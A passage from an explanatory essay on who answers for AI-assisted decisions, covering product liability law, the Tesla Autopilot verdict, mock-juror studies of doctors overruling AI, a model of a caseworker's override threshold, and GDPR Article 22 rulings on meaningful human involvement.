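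None of this helps the 300 benefits claimants much. The European Union's directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A wrongly stopped payment is a purely economic loss, and neither that nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. Medically recognised psychological damage does count, so a claimant who became ill after losing an income might have a case, but the compensation would cover losses caused by the illness, not the missing benefit. The claimant would also have to show that the fraud-detection software lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, which is hard to argue about a program that sorts claims.

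The separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, might have helped claimants more. It would have made it easier to sue anyone, including a deployer, whose fault had caused harm through AI, and to do so for a wider range of losses. Claimants can still seek compensation under data-protection law from an agency that processes their data unlawfully, and they can bring whatever claims national law allows against public bodies. Those claims are against the agency, which also sets the caseload.

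Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so the old directive will continue to govern many systems already in use. However, a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning.

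### Replacing the person in the seat, or sharing the bill

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company that wants approval for a self-driving car to agree to answer for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that occur while the car is driving itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operating company is responsible for overseeing the vehicle. The government aims to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

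The Act has unusually careful rules for the moment when the human has to take over. The car must give a warning that the user can perceive and leave them enough time to regain control, and the user keeps their immunity until that time is up. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. This arrangement works because a car's software can record exactly who was driving at each moment. There is no comparable handover when a caseworker and a fraud system contribute to the same decision.

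Compensation is handled separately. Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then claim against the manufacturer. Victims don't have to wait for the two companies to settle who was at fault.

In August 2025 an American federal jury divided responsibility for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, finding Tesla 33% responsible. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs before the verdict. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

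The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and Tesla's share at about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee deserved sole blame and that carmakers don't insure the world against reckless drivers. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) describes a brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share. That limit would cut Tesla's total from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

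Dividing the blame matches the intuition that a man looking for his phone and a company that encouraged him to trust the car can both be at fault. But it is less satisfactory for victims, because the driver's share was about $86 million, far more than most individuals could ever pay. Under the European Union's directive, if a court found the car defective, the manufacturer would owe bystanders full compensation whatever the driver had done. McGee's carelessness could reduce only any claim he made himself. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes in the Florida case.

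Since 1 January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had made a similar argument to a British Columbia tribunal, claiming that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the airline wasn't responsible for the chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded the passenger C$812, as Medsker and Virmani recount.

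The California law stops an agency from blaming its software but leaves other defences intact, including that another person was at fault. The agency may therefore have more reason to blame the reviewer. The court still decides how to divide responsibility among the developer, the agency and the caseworker.

### A name for the system and a name for each case

Legislators who want a particular person to answer for an AI system often choose the reviewer, because her name is already on the decision. They could instead make somebody senior answerable. Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager for each of their main areas of business. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and if the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

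At the benefits agency, such a person might be the director of payments. She would answer for buying the system, setting the caseload, measuring the error rate and deciding whether to switch the system off. She can't say whether anyone read a particular claimant's payslips. The caseworker can, but she can't explain why she had only three minutes to read them. Unless the agency names both, either nobody is answerable for the 300 predictable mistakes or the claimant has nobody who knows his case.

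The conditions for fair responsibility apply to the director too. If a minister bought the software, set the budget and refused to let her suspend the system, she too would be taking the blame for an outcome she had little control over. The EU's product liability rules avoid this problem by making companies pay, but a company can treat compensation as an ordinary expense, while a named director has her career at stake.

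### The case for holding individuals responsible

There are good reasons to leave some responsibility with individuals rather than move it all up to the organisation. People who expect to have to explain a decision have a reason to read the file first. Crootof and colleagues note a common fear that officials will hand difficult decisions to algorithms to escape responsibility, and that would be easy in an agency where nobody answers for individual cases. In a large organisation, so many people also contribute to an outcome that each can honestly deny having caused it.

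Responsibility can also strengthen the reviewer's position. A doctor or engineer who must answer personally for a decision has grounds to refuse to sign until the evidence is adequate. The caseworker can make the same argument to her manager against signing 150 times a day, but only if her signature means that she has checked the payslips.

Facing the person who decided has some value for the claimant that he wouldn't get from a legal department's letter, even one with a payment. He can ask what she saw, correct her, and perhaps get an apology from someone who remembers his name.

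These arguments support making the caseworker explain her decisions and disciplining her when she neglects evidence she had time to read. They support making her pay compensation much less strongly. She could not compensate 300 claimants, and in most legal systems her employer would ordinarily be liable for her negligence at work anyway. Being more careful also wouldn't help her find an averaging error that is hidden from her on the screen, and fear of blame may lead her to favour whichever mistake is less likely to be traced to her.

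The reviewer may also be the wrong person to answer to the claimant. If his payment stopped because the software averaged his wages, she can apologise, but she can't change the formula or find the other people it has harmed. An agency could address part of this problem by requiring a written record before it disciplines a reviewer for missing an error. The record should state her caseload that day, what the screen showed, and whether she could have cleared the flag alone, and the director should have to sign it.

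## How liability changes the reviewer's judgement

An agency that disciplines a caseworker for one missed error changes how she decides later cases. She can rarely be certain whether a flag is right. If a wrong decision can harm her, she has a reason to choose the option that is safest for her, even if another is more likely to be correct.

### How sure she must be to override

Let *p* be the caseworker's belief, after looking at a file, that the AI is wrong. Let *A* be the penalty she expects for wrongly agreeing with it, and *O* the penalty she expects for wrongly overriding it. Agreeing is a mistake with probability *p*, so it costs her *p* × *A* on average. Overriding is a mistake with probability 1 − *p* and costs her (1 − *p*) × *O*. Overriding is safer for her only if

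*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, which rearranges to *p* > *O* / (*A* + *O*).

The penalties include anything she would rather avoid, from a reprimand to a lawsuit, each weighted by the chance that someone notices the mistake. If her managers check confirmed and cleared flags equally often and penalise both mistakes equally, *A* equals *O* and her threshold is 50%. If they instead check every flag she clears but only a quarter of those she confirms, *O* is four times *A*, and she needs to be 80% sure a flag is wrong before she overrides it. If claimants appeal against wrongly stopped payments and a tribunal criticises her by name, while missed fraud is rarely discovered, *A* might be four times *O*, and her threshold falls to 20%.

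| Penalties | Threshold | A flag she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong | A flag she thinks is 30% likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Clears it | Confirms it |
| *O* is four times *A* | 80% | Confirms it | Confirms it |
| *A* is four times *O* | 20% | Clears it | Clears it |

If her estimates are accurate, 60 of every 100 flags she thinks are 60% likely to be wrong will be wrong. With an 80% threshold, she confirms them all and makes 60 mistakes, instead of the 40 she would make by clearing them. With a 20% threshold, she clears all the flags she thinks are 30% likely to be wrong and makes 70 mistakes per 100 instead of 30. Her skill is the same in every row. Raising the threshold lowers both her detection rate and her false override rate, so these rates partly reflect the agency's disciplinary policy.

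The 50% threshold produces the fewest mistakes, but that may not be what the agency wants. It earlier put the cost of a wrongly stopped payment at €3,000 and the cost of a wrongly cleared claim at €1,000. On those figures, the best threshold is 25%, so a caseworker whose 20% threshold seems reckless is closer to what the agency wants than one who uses 50%. Penalties for the two mistakes in the same three-to-one ratio would align her interests with the agency's, and multiplying both penalties by ten wouldn't change the threshold.

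### What mock jurors think of doctors who overrule an AI

For doctors, these penalties depend partly on how a jury would see the mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had been used, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rates.

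In the brain-bleed case without AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it, although the radiologist had made the same mistake. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, calls this an "AI penalty" and suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third.

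Hindsight may also contribute. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) quotes radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse the person who missed it. If an AI marked the bleed at the time, the patient's lawyer has even better evidence that the radiologist could have seen it.

The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose missing a lesion is four times as bad for a radiologist as ordering a needless follow-up scan. She will then order the scan whenever she thinks the chance of disease exceeds 20%, whether the AI marks the image as abnormal or normal. Liability therefore makes her defer to the AI's alarms unless she is at least 80% sure they are wrong, and defensively override its all-clears. If missing something the AI found makes her 50% more likely to lose a lawsuit,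 as the brain-bleed figures suggest, her threshold for dismissing an alarm rises from 80% to 86%. She then also orders scans for flagged patients with a 14–20% chance of disease.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researcher Grayson Baird argues that radiologists have an incentive to practice defensive testing, and that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, calls the idea that AI leads to defensive testing plausible but untested.

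Bernstein's team also found that the radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the difference came from the procedure. The experiment can't show whether participants valued the second reading or the independent first opinion. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

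### Following advice and following custom

A reviewer who overrules an AI may also depart from normal practice, and jurors might object to either. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tried to separate the two. In March 2020 they recruited 2,000 American adults and asked each to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

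In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The results are easiest to compare by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
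|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

In 2020, doctors were rated 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed with them, whichever dose the patient received. Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and these show the same pattern, but the advantage had shrunk to 0.42 points. The doctor who went against both the AI and normal practice also scored above the midpoint of the scale in all three later groups. If these ratings indicate how verdicts would go, the pressure to follow an AI is real but fairly weak.

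Both teams conclude that doctors have a legal incentive to accept an AI's advice when it matches standard care. When the advice departed from standard care, the 2023–24 participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable, which leaves the doctor some discretion. The German doctors were more lenient than the public overall, but they too rated a colleague lower for rejecting standard advice, so having experts decide such cases might not remove the incentive.

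The results of these experiments may not hold in real cases, where jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, and most claims settle before trial. The scenarios also begin after the patient has been harmed. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may reduce the risk of a lawsuit by overruling it, because the patient is then less likely to be harmed.

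### Whether doctors actually defer

*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, reports that most doctors would rely on themselves or a colleague if they disagreed with an AI. But doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendations. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, fear of a lawsuit affected more than half.

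In a small experiment reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. In three of the sessions, the radiologists also saw results they believed came from an AI. The researchers had invented these results and deliberately made 12 of them wrong. They told the radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. They excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story.

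| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless follow-up when the AI wrongly marked an image abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer when the AI wrongly marked an image normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The radiologists followed the AI's wrong results more often when a record of their disagreement would remain. This fits the idea that they were protecting themselves, but the evidence is slight. The difference in needless follow-ups comes from five people reading eight images each, so it is only about two decisions out of forty. The difference in missed cancers was not statistically significant. Nobody faced a real lawsuit, which may have weakened the effect. Most of the extra errors appeared even when the radiologists expected the AI's results to be deleted, so removing the threat of blame would probably leave much of the deference in place.

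### Whether the law requires deference

A doctor's fear of disagreeing with an AI may turn out to be legally justified. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually push doctors to defer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Machines become demonstrably better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis.
2. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with the standard of care, and that standard comes to include using the better method.
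3. A doctor who overrules the machine and turns out to be wrong has then rejected the option with the better odds, which is "a terrible malpractice risk".
4. Doctors stop overruling it, hospitals need fewer of them, and fewer people learn to diagnose without it.

They also describe a longer-term danger. If nearly all the diagnoses in medical databases come from machines, and doctors act on them, the records will contain few cases of anyone trying something else. A machine that consistently misreads one set of symptoms could keep doing so because no data would reveal the better treatment, and the fear of lawsuits would have made medicine less safe. They propose making meaningful participation by a doctor part of the standard of care, and admit that this would be expensive.

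*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examined how American law would treat doctors who use AI. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, it concluded that a doctor who follows standard care is protected whatever the AI recommends, so the safest way to use AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. HealthExec reports that Price, Gerke and Cohen expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they punished anyone for rejecting its advice. Practitioners seem to see it similarly. In focus groups described by Medical Economics (2025), 18 American and European surgeons didn't regard AI as part of today's standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

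Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice and that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that an AI system's better average performance cannot by itself create a duty to follow its recommendations, partly because a system can be better overall and worse for patients with rare conditions. Such a duty could arise only if the system has regulatory approval, a recognised body endorses it, it suits the patient, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation.

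This convincingly answers the claim that English doctors must already defer, but it is a weaker answer to the longer-term prediction. Once Berz's conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the advice needs a clinical explanation, and unease isn't enough. That is close to what Froomkin and colleagues feared. The British mammography results have also made their premise that machines would outperform doctors much less speculative than it was in 2019. Berz's requirement that doctors be able to understand the output is a proposal, and if courts didn't adopt it, the pressure to defer would arrive sooner.

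*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### Errors that nobody reports

Blame also affects what a reviewer does after a mistake. Suppose the caseworker later realises that a flag she confirmed rested on averaged wages. Reporting the mistake would help the claimant and could help the agency find everyone else flagged for the same reason. But she would certainly be reprimanded for reporting it, while an unreported mistake might be discovered only one time in ten. If she considers just her own interests, she will report it only if the penalty for being caught concealing a mistake is more than ten times the penalty for admitting one.

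This is a prediction from incentives, since the experiments on jurors and radiologists measured verdicts and readings, not whether anyone reported an error. But an override is also a kind of error report, because it records that a person thought the system was wrong. If fear of blame raises the caseworker's threshold to 80%, the agency gets fewer overrides, and the system looks more accurate than it is.

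Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, which would let a hospital study the disagreements. But Bernstein and colleagues found some evidence that radiologists disagree with the AI less when its result stays on file. If the hospital deleted the results to avoid this, it would lose the data it needs to find the AI's errors. Berz adds that English courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve information it controlled.

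### Keeping a reviewer for the blame

The agency's incentives matter as much as the caseworker's. Reviewing all 10,000 flags costs it €200,000 a year, and 500 of the flags are wrong. If her signature spares the agency more than €400 of trouble for each wrong flag, employing her pays for itself even if she never corrects one. Giving her more time would cost more and might not make her better at absorbing blame. It could even make her worse at it, because a reviewer with real power will sometimes overrule the system and expose its faults.

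Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures. A reviewer who can only stop the process, and lacks the time or confidence to do so, is poorly placed to prevent most of these failures. If an inquiry blames the reviewer for all of them, the agency has no reason to fix problems in the other four categories.

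It is hard to know how often organisations do this deliberately, because they wouldn't write it in a job description. The financial motive is also limited where an employer must pay for its employees' negligence anyway. But the agency can still avoid political embarrassment, and the provider can keep its contract. An agency could also reach the same result without bad intent, by never reconsidering a review step that causes it no trouble.

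### When liability makes people more careful

The best argument for liability is that it gives the reviewer a reason to look. Let *k* be what it costs the caseworker, in effort and lost time, to check a file properly. If she confirms every flag unread and a share *e* of them is wrong, each one costs her *e* × *A* on average. If checking would settle the question, it is worth her while only when

*e* × *A* > *k*.

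If 5% of flags are wrong, the penalty for wrongly agreeing must be more than 20 times the cost of checking to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. If the provider improves the system so that only 1% are wrong, the penalty must be more than 100 times that cost. A penalty that once kept the reviewer attentive can therefore become too small as the AI improves.

The agency could respond by raising *A*, but that also changes her threshold. If the two penalties start out equal and the agency multiplies *A* by five, she starts reading the files again but clears any flag that she thinks is more than 17% likely to be wrong. Raising both penalties together would avoid this. Neither change helps if she has three minutes per flag and needs ten. Once she is checking as carefully as her time allows, a larger penalty can only make her more defensive or more likely to leave.

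Liability is therefore most likely to improve care when the reviewer can respond by finding out more. A radiologist who wants protection from a lawsuit could adopt the double reading that mock jurors favoured, which might also improve accuracy. But a caseworker with no access to payslips can only choose which kind of mistake to risk. Little research shows which response is more common. The 2025 review found only three studies that explored malpractice and four that explored liability.

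### A model of the penalties courts will enforce

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) mathematically derives a ceiling on the penalties that a provider promises in a contract. In the model, a customer can't see whether a provider keeps competent people behind its AI, but the provider can make its claim credible by pledging to pay if the work fails. Because some failures can't be proved, the pledged payment has to exceed the loss. If the customer can prove only half of the failures, the payment must be at least twice the loss.

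English courts won't enforce a payment for breach of contract that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer suggests that keeping human skills available could count as such an interest, but only where pledges are large enough to make providers maintain those skills. What courts will enforce then depends on what the market expects them to enforce. If *m* is the multiple of the loss that the parties expect a court to enforce, the next expected multiple is

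1 + *λ* × *F*(*m*).

Here *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a pledge of that size works, and *λ* is the extra multiple that courts allow when they recognise the interest. Bauer sets *λ* at 3 for England. If the parties expect courts to enforce twice the loss, pledges work in about 46% of cases, the average enforced multiple is 2.38, and expectations rise until they reach four times the loss. If the parties expect 1.5 times the loss, pledges work in under 1% of cases, and expectations fall to plain compensation. The dividing line between these outcomes is an expected multiple of 1.77. In the model, a long enough loss of insurance cover can push the market below that line, and restoring the cover doesn't bring it back.

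A computer has checked the central part of the logic, so the doubts are about the assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest, and calibrated the figures instead of estimating them from court decisions. The dividing line also depends on assuming that contracts always promise the maximum multiple but that courts judge whether a pledge works by the multiple the market expects. Bauer shows that the line would disappear if courts enforced the expected multiple whenever they recognised the interest. The parties could largely avoid the ceiling by making the payment part of the main bargain instead of a penalty for breach, so Bauer limits the social cost to that of drafting such contracts. Bauer also discloses running a compliance firm.

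The model helps show why a promise of human oversight may be worth little if the provider can't credibly be made to pay when it fails. It doesn't show how harshly an agency should punish a caseworker, because a penalty changes how she judges each flag, and Bauer's equations don't include a reviewer whose judgement changes in this way. The provider also has to pay on its pledge when the work fails, whether or not anyone was attentive, so it might reduce its exposure more cheaply by improving the software than by keeping its people in practice.

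## The claim to a human decision and its cost in accuracy

Even a perfectly accurate fraud system might leave some claimants feeling wronged. If the software correctly stops a woman's payment, she could still say that the agency owed her a person's attention before cutting off her income. Lawyers usually describe this as a claim of dignity, and European legislators have based several rights on it.

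Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument. On the strong version, being judged by a machine is disrespectful in itself, and a person makes the decision more humane simply by being a person. On the weak version, the human matters because of what a human can do for the claimant, such as hear her side, give her reasons and let her contest the result.

### Whether a machine's judgement is disrespectful

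The strong version usually rests on the idea of objectification, or treating a person as a thing. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave worries that an organisation's records about someone, their "data shadow", can come to count for more than the person. The fraud system processes the claimant's wages, dates and addresses, and nothing she says can affect the score unless somebody records it as data.

But a caseworker who reads the same file and never phones her treats her much the same, so objectification can't by itself explain why the decider has to be human. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a better explanation, arguing that equality requires decision-makers and the people they judge to be able to change places. A judge could one day stand trial, and a caseworker could lose their job and claim benefits, but software can do neither. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) note in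 *Strange Loops* that this value doesn't depend on how good the decisions are.

People accept some grave decisions that no person makes. If one passenger has to go overboard to save the rest, drawing lots may be the best way to choose. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suggest that a lottery appeals to us in this case because it excludes anyone's opinion about who deserves to live. A defender of the strong version can answer that drawing lots involves no judgement of the loser, whereas flagging a claimant for fraud accuses them of dishonesty. That is a good answer, but it limits the argument to decisions that judge someone's character or conduct, so it doesn't give anyone a claim to have a human calculate their weekly benefit rate.

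The weak version depends on what machines can't do, and that is changing. An AI system can now hold a telephone conversation, record an objection and reply to it. If the agency let such a system restore payments, and it listened and explained itself as well as a good caseworker does, someone who holds only the weak version should be satisfied. Anyone who still objected would presumably hold the strong version, or doubt that the system would change its answer.

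### The people a less accurate human wrongs

A claimant who loses her income by mistake also suffers an indignity, even if her caseworker is kind. Crootof and colleagues accept that protecting dignity may have to be balanced against other serious harms, including other harms to dignity.

In the benefits example, this conflict is milder than it looks from the error totals. Reviewing every flag increased total errors, but it cut the number of honest claimants who lost their payments from 500 to 300. The reviewer's extra mistakes favoured claimants, at the taxpayer's expense. Cases are harder when the human makes more mistakes against the people being judged.

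Sentencing can be like that. Suppose a court sentences 1,000 offenders, 200 of whom would reoffend if they stayed out of prison, and has room to imprison 400. Suppose also that the software predicts reoffending a little better than the judge does.

| | Software decides | Judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Left free and reoffend | 60 | 80 |
| Left free and don't reoffend | 540 | 520 |
| Imprisoned, would have reoffended | 140 | 120 |
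| Imprisoned, would not have reoffended | 260 | 280 |

Because the number of prison places is fixed, each additional reoffender whom the judge leaves free means that someone who wouldn't reoffend goes to prison instead. For the 800 offenders who wouldn't reoffend, the risk of prison rises from 32.5% to 35%. Many of them might accept that in return for a hearing before a person. But the lower accuracy also harms the victims of the 20 additional reoffenders. Nobody asked those victims, and a defendant who can waive some accuracy on his own behalf can't do so on theirs.

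Crootof and colleagues still think that dignity and reason-giving might justify a central role for the judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, which they call "an immense if". The bail study described earlier makes that more plausible, because nine in ten judges did worse than the tool, although bail decisions are quicker and narrower than sentencing. A better reason to keep the judge is that sentencing involves more than predicting reoffending. A sentence also expresses how blameworthy the offender was, and no later event can show whether that judgment was right. France bans automated decision-making in the courts altogether.

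Missile defence is at the other extreme because, as Crootof and colleagues observe, an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision about whether to shoot it down. The same is true of a sewer that software selects for repair. A human might still be useful in missile defence, for example by noticing that the target is an airliner. But the passengers' most obvious claim is not to be shot at by mistake, and that claim is best served by whichever arrangement makes such a mistake least likely.

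The benefits agency falls between the two. Calling someone a fraud judges their conduct, as a criminal sentence does, but most of the evidence is dates and sums that better records could settle.

### Europe's restriction on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

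Stopping a benefit is plainly significant, so the agency needs either a law that permits automatic stops or a human who is really involved in the decision. In 2018 guidelines, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, the EU's data protection regulators said that an organisation can't escape the article by "fabricating human involvement" and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines are not law, but they make it risky to rely on a caseworker who approves everything without reading it.

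The EU Court of Justice went further in 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender wouldn't know how the score was produced and the agency, which did know, wouldn't owe the applicant an explanation.

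This matters to anyone relying on a reviewer's signature. Baum and Laux say their causal analysis can't settle whether a score legally counts as a decision. The benefits caseworker could be a gate in their sense, because no payment stops without her, and the law could still treat the flag she nearly always confirms as the decision. But the Court ruled on a score that passed between two organisations, so applying that ruling to a flag that stays inside one agency would extend it.

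In February 2025, the Court ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as poor. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

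### The Uber drivers

Dutch courts have examined what counts as human involvement in practice. Several drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that two members of its risk team had to agree before any deactivation, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in April 2023 because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the court wasn't persuaded that their part was much more than symbolic. Requiring two people to agree therefore doesn't establish that either of them made a real decision.

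The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824.99 million, as Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Uber's software had temporarily blocked accounts for suspected fraud and permanently closed the accounts of some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had broken the rule against fully automated decisions and had also failed to tell drivers about these decisions. It says the violations have stopped. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

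Hennis argues that the duty under Article 22 falls on the organisation that makes the decision about the person, regardless of who built the software, and that no contract can transfer it to a supplier. This is right for most purchased software, including the benefits agency's. But under SCHUFA, a supplier that computes scores from its own records may be making the decision itself.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

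In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, in a separate measure from the one that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could then argue that automation was necessary even if it employed people able to read loan applications.

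Member states appear to have resisted the changes to Article 22's structure. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that seemed to drop them. That text is weak evidence of the position member states finally agreed on 21 October, because the presidency of the Council, where they negotiate, had presented five compromise texts by June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rijo (2026) reported on 25 October, in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, that Parliament had none, so the existing article still applies.

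### Britain's opposite starting point

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the inherited Article 22 with four new articles of the UK GDPR, 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. These generally allow organisations to make significant decisions without a human if they provide safeguards.

- **Article 22A** says that a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour.
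- **Article 22B** keeps a restriction for sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or else a substantial public interest together with a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it.
- **Article 22C** requires the organisation to tell people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
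- **Article 22D** lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

Under these rules, a British agency's software could stop an ordinary unemployment payment, and the claimant could then ask for a person to review the decision. A disability benefit would be harder to automate because the file contains health data. The British approach fits the weak version of the dignity argument quite well, since it secures a hearing for anyone who asks. It offers much less to someone who thinks a machine shouldn't have judged her at all. The claimant also has to request the review herself, and she may have no income while she works out how.

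In its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the new articles, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Under the guidance, a decision may count as solely automated even with a reviewer if she habitually defers to the system or can't interpret its output. The decisions of two caseworkers with the same job description could therefore be classified differently because only one of them reads the files.

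Under both the British and European rules, the special rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply only when no human was meaningfully involved. If the benefits agency gives its caseworker enough time and authority to be meaningfully involved, the claimant loses those rights, although she may still have an ordinary appeal. An agency might therefore add a reviewer mainly to avoid having to answer claimants. That would satisfy the strong version of the dignity argument while removing some of what the weak version requires.

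### A human decision before the account closes

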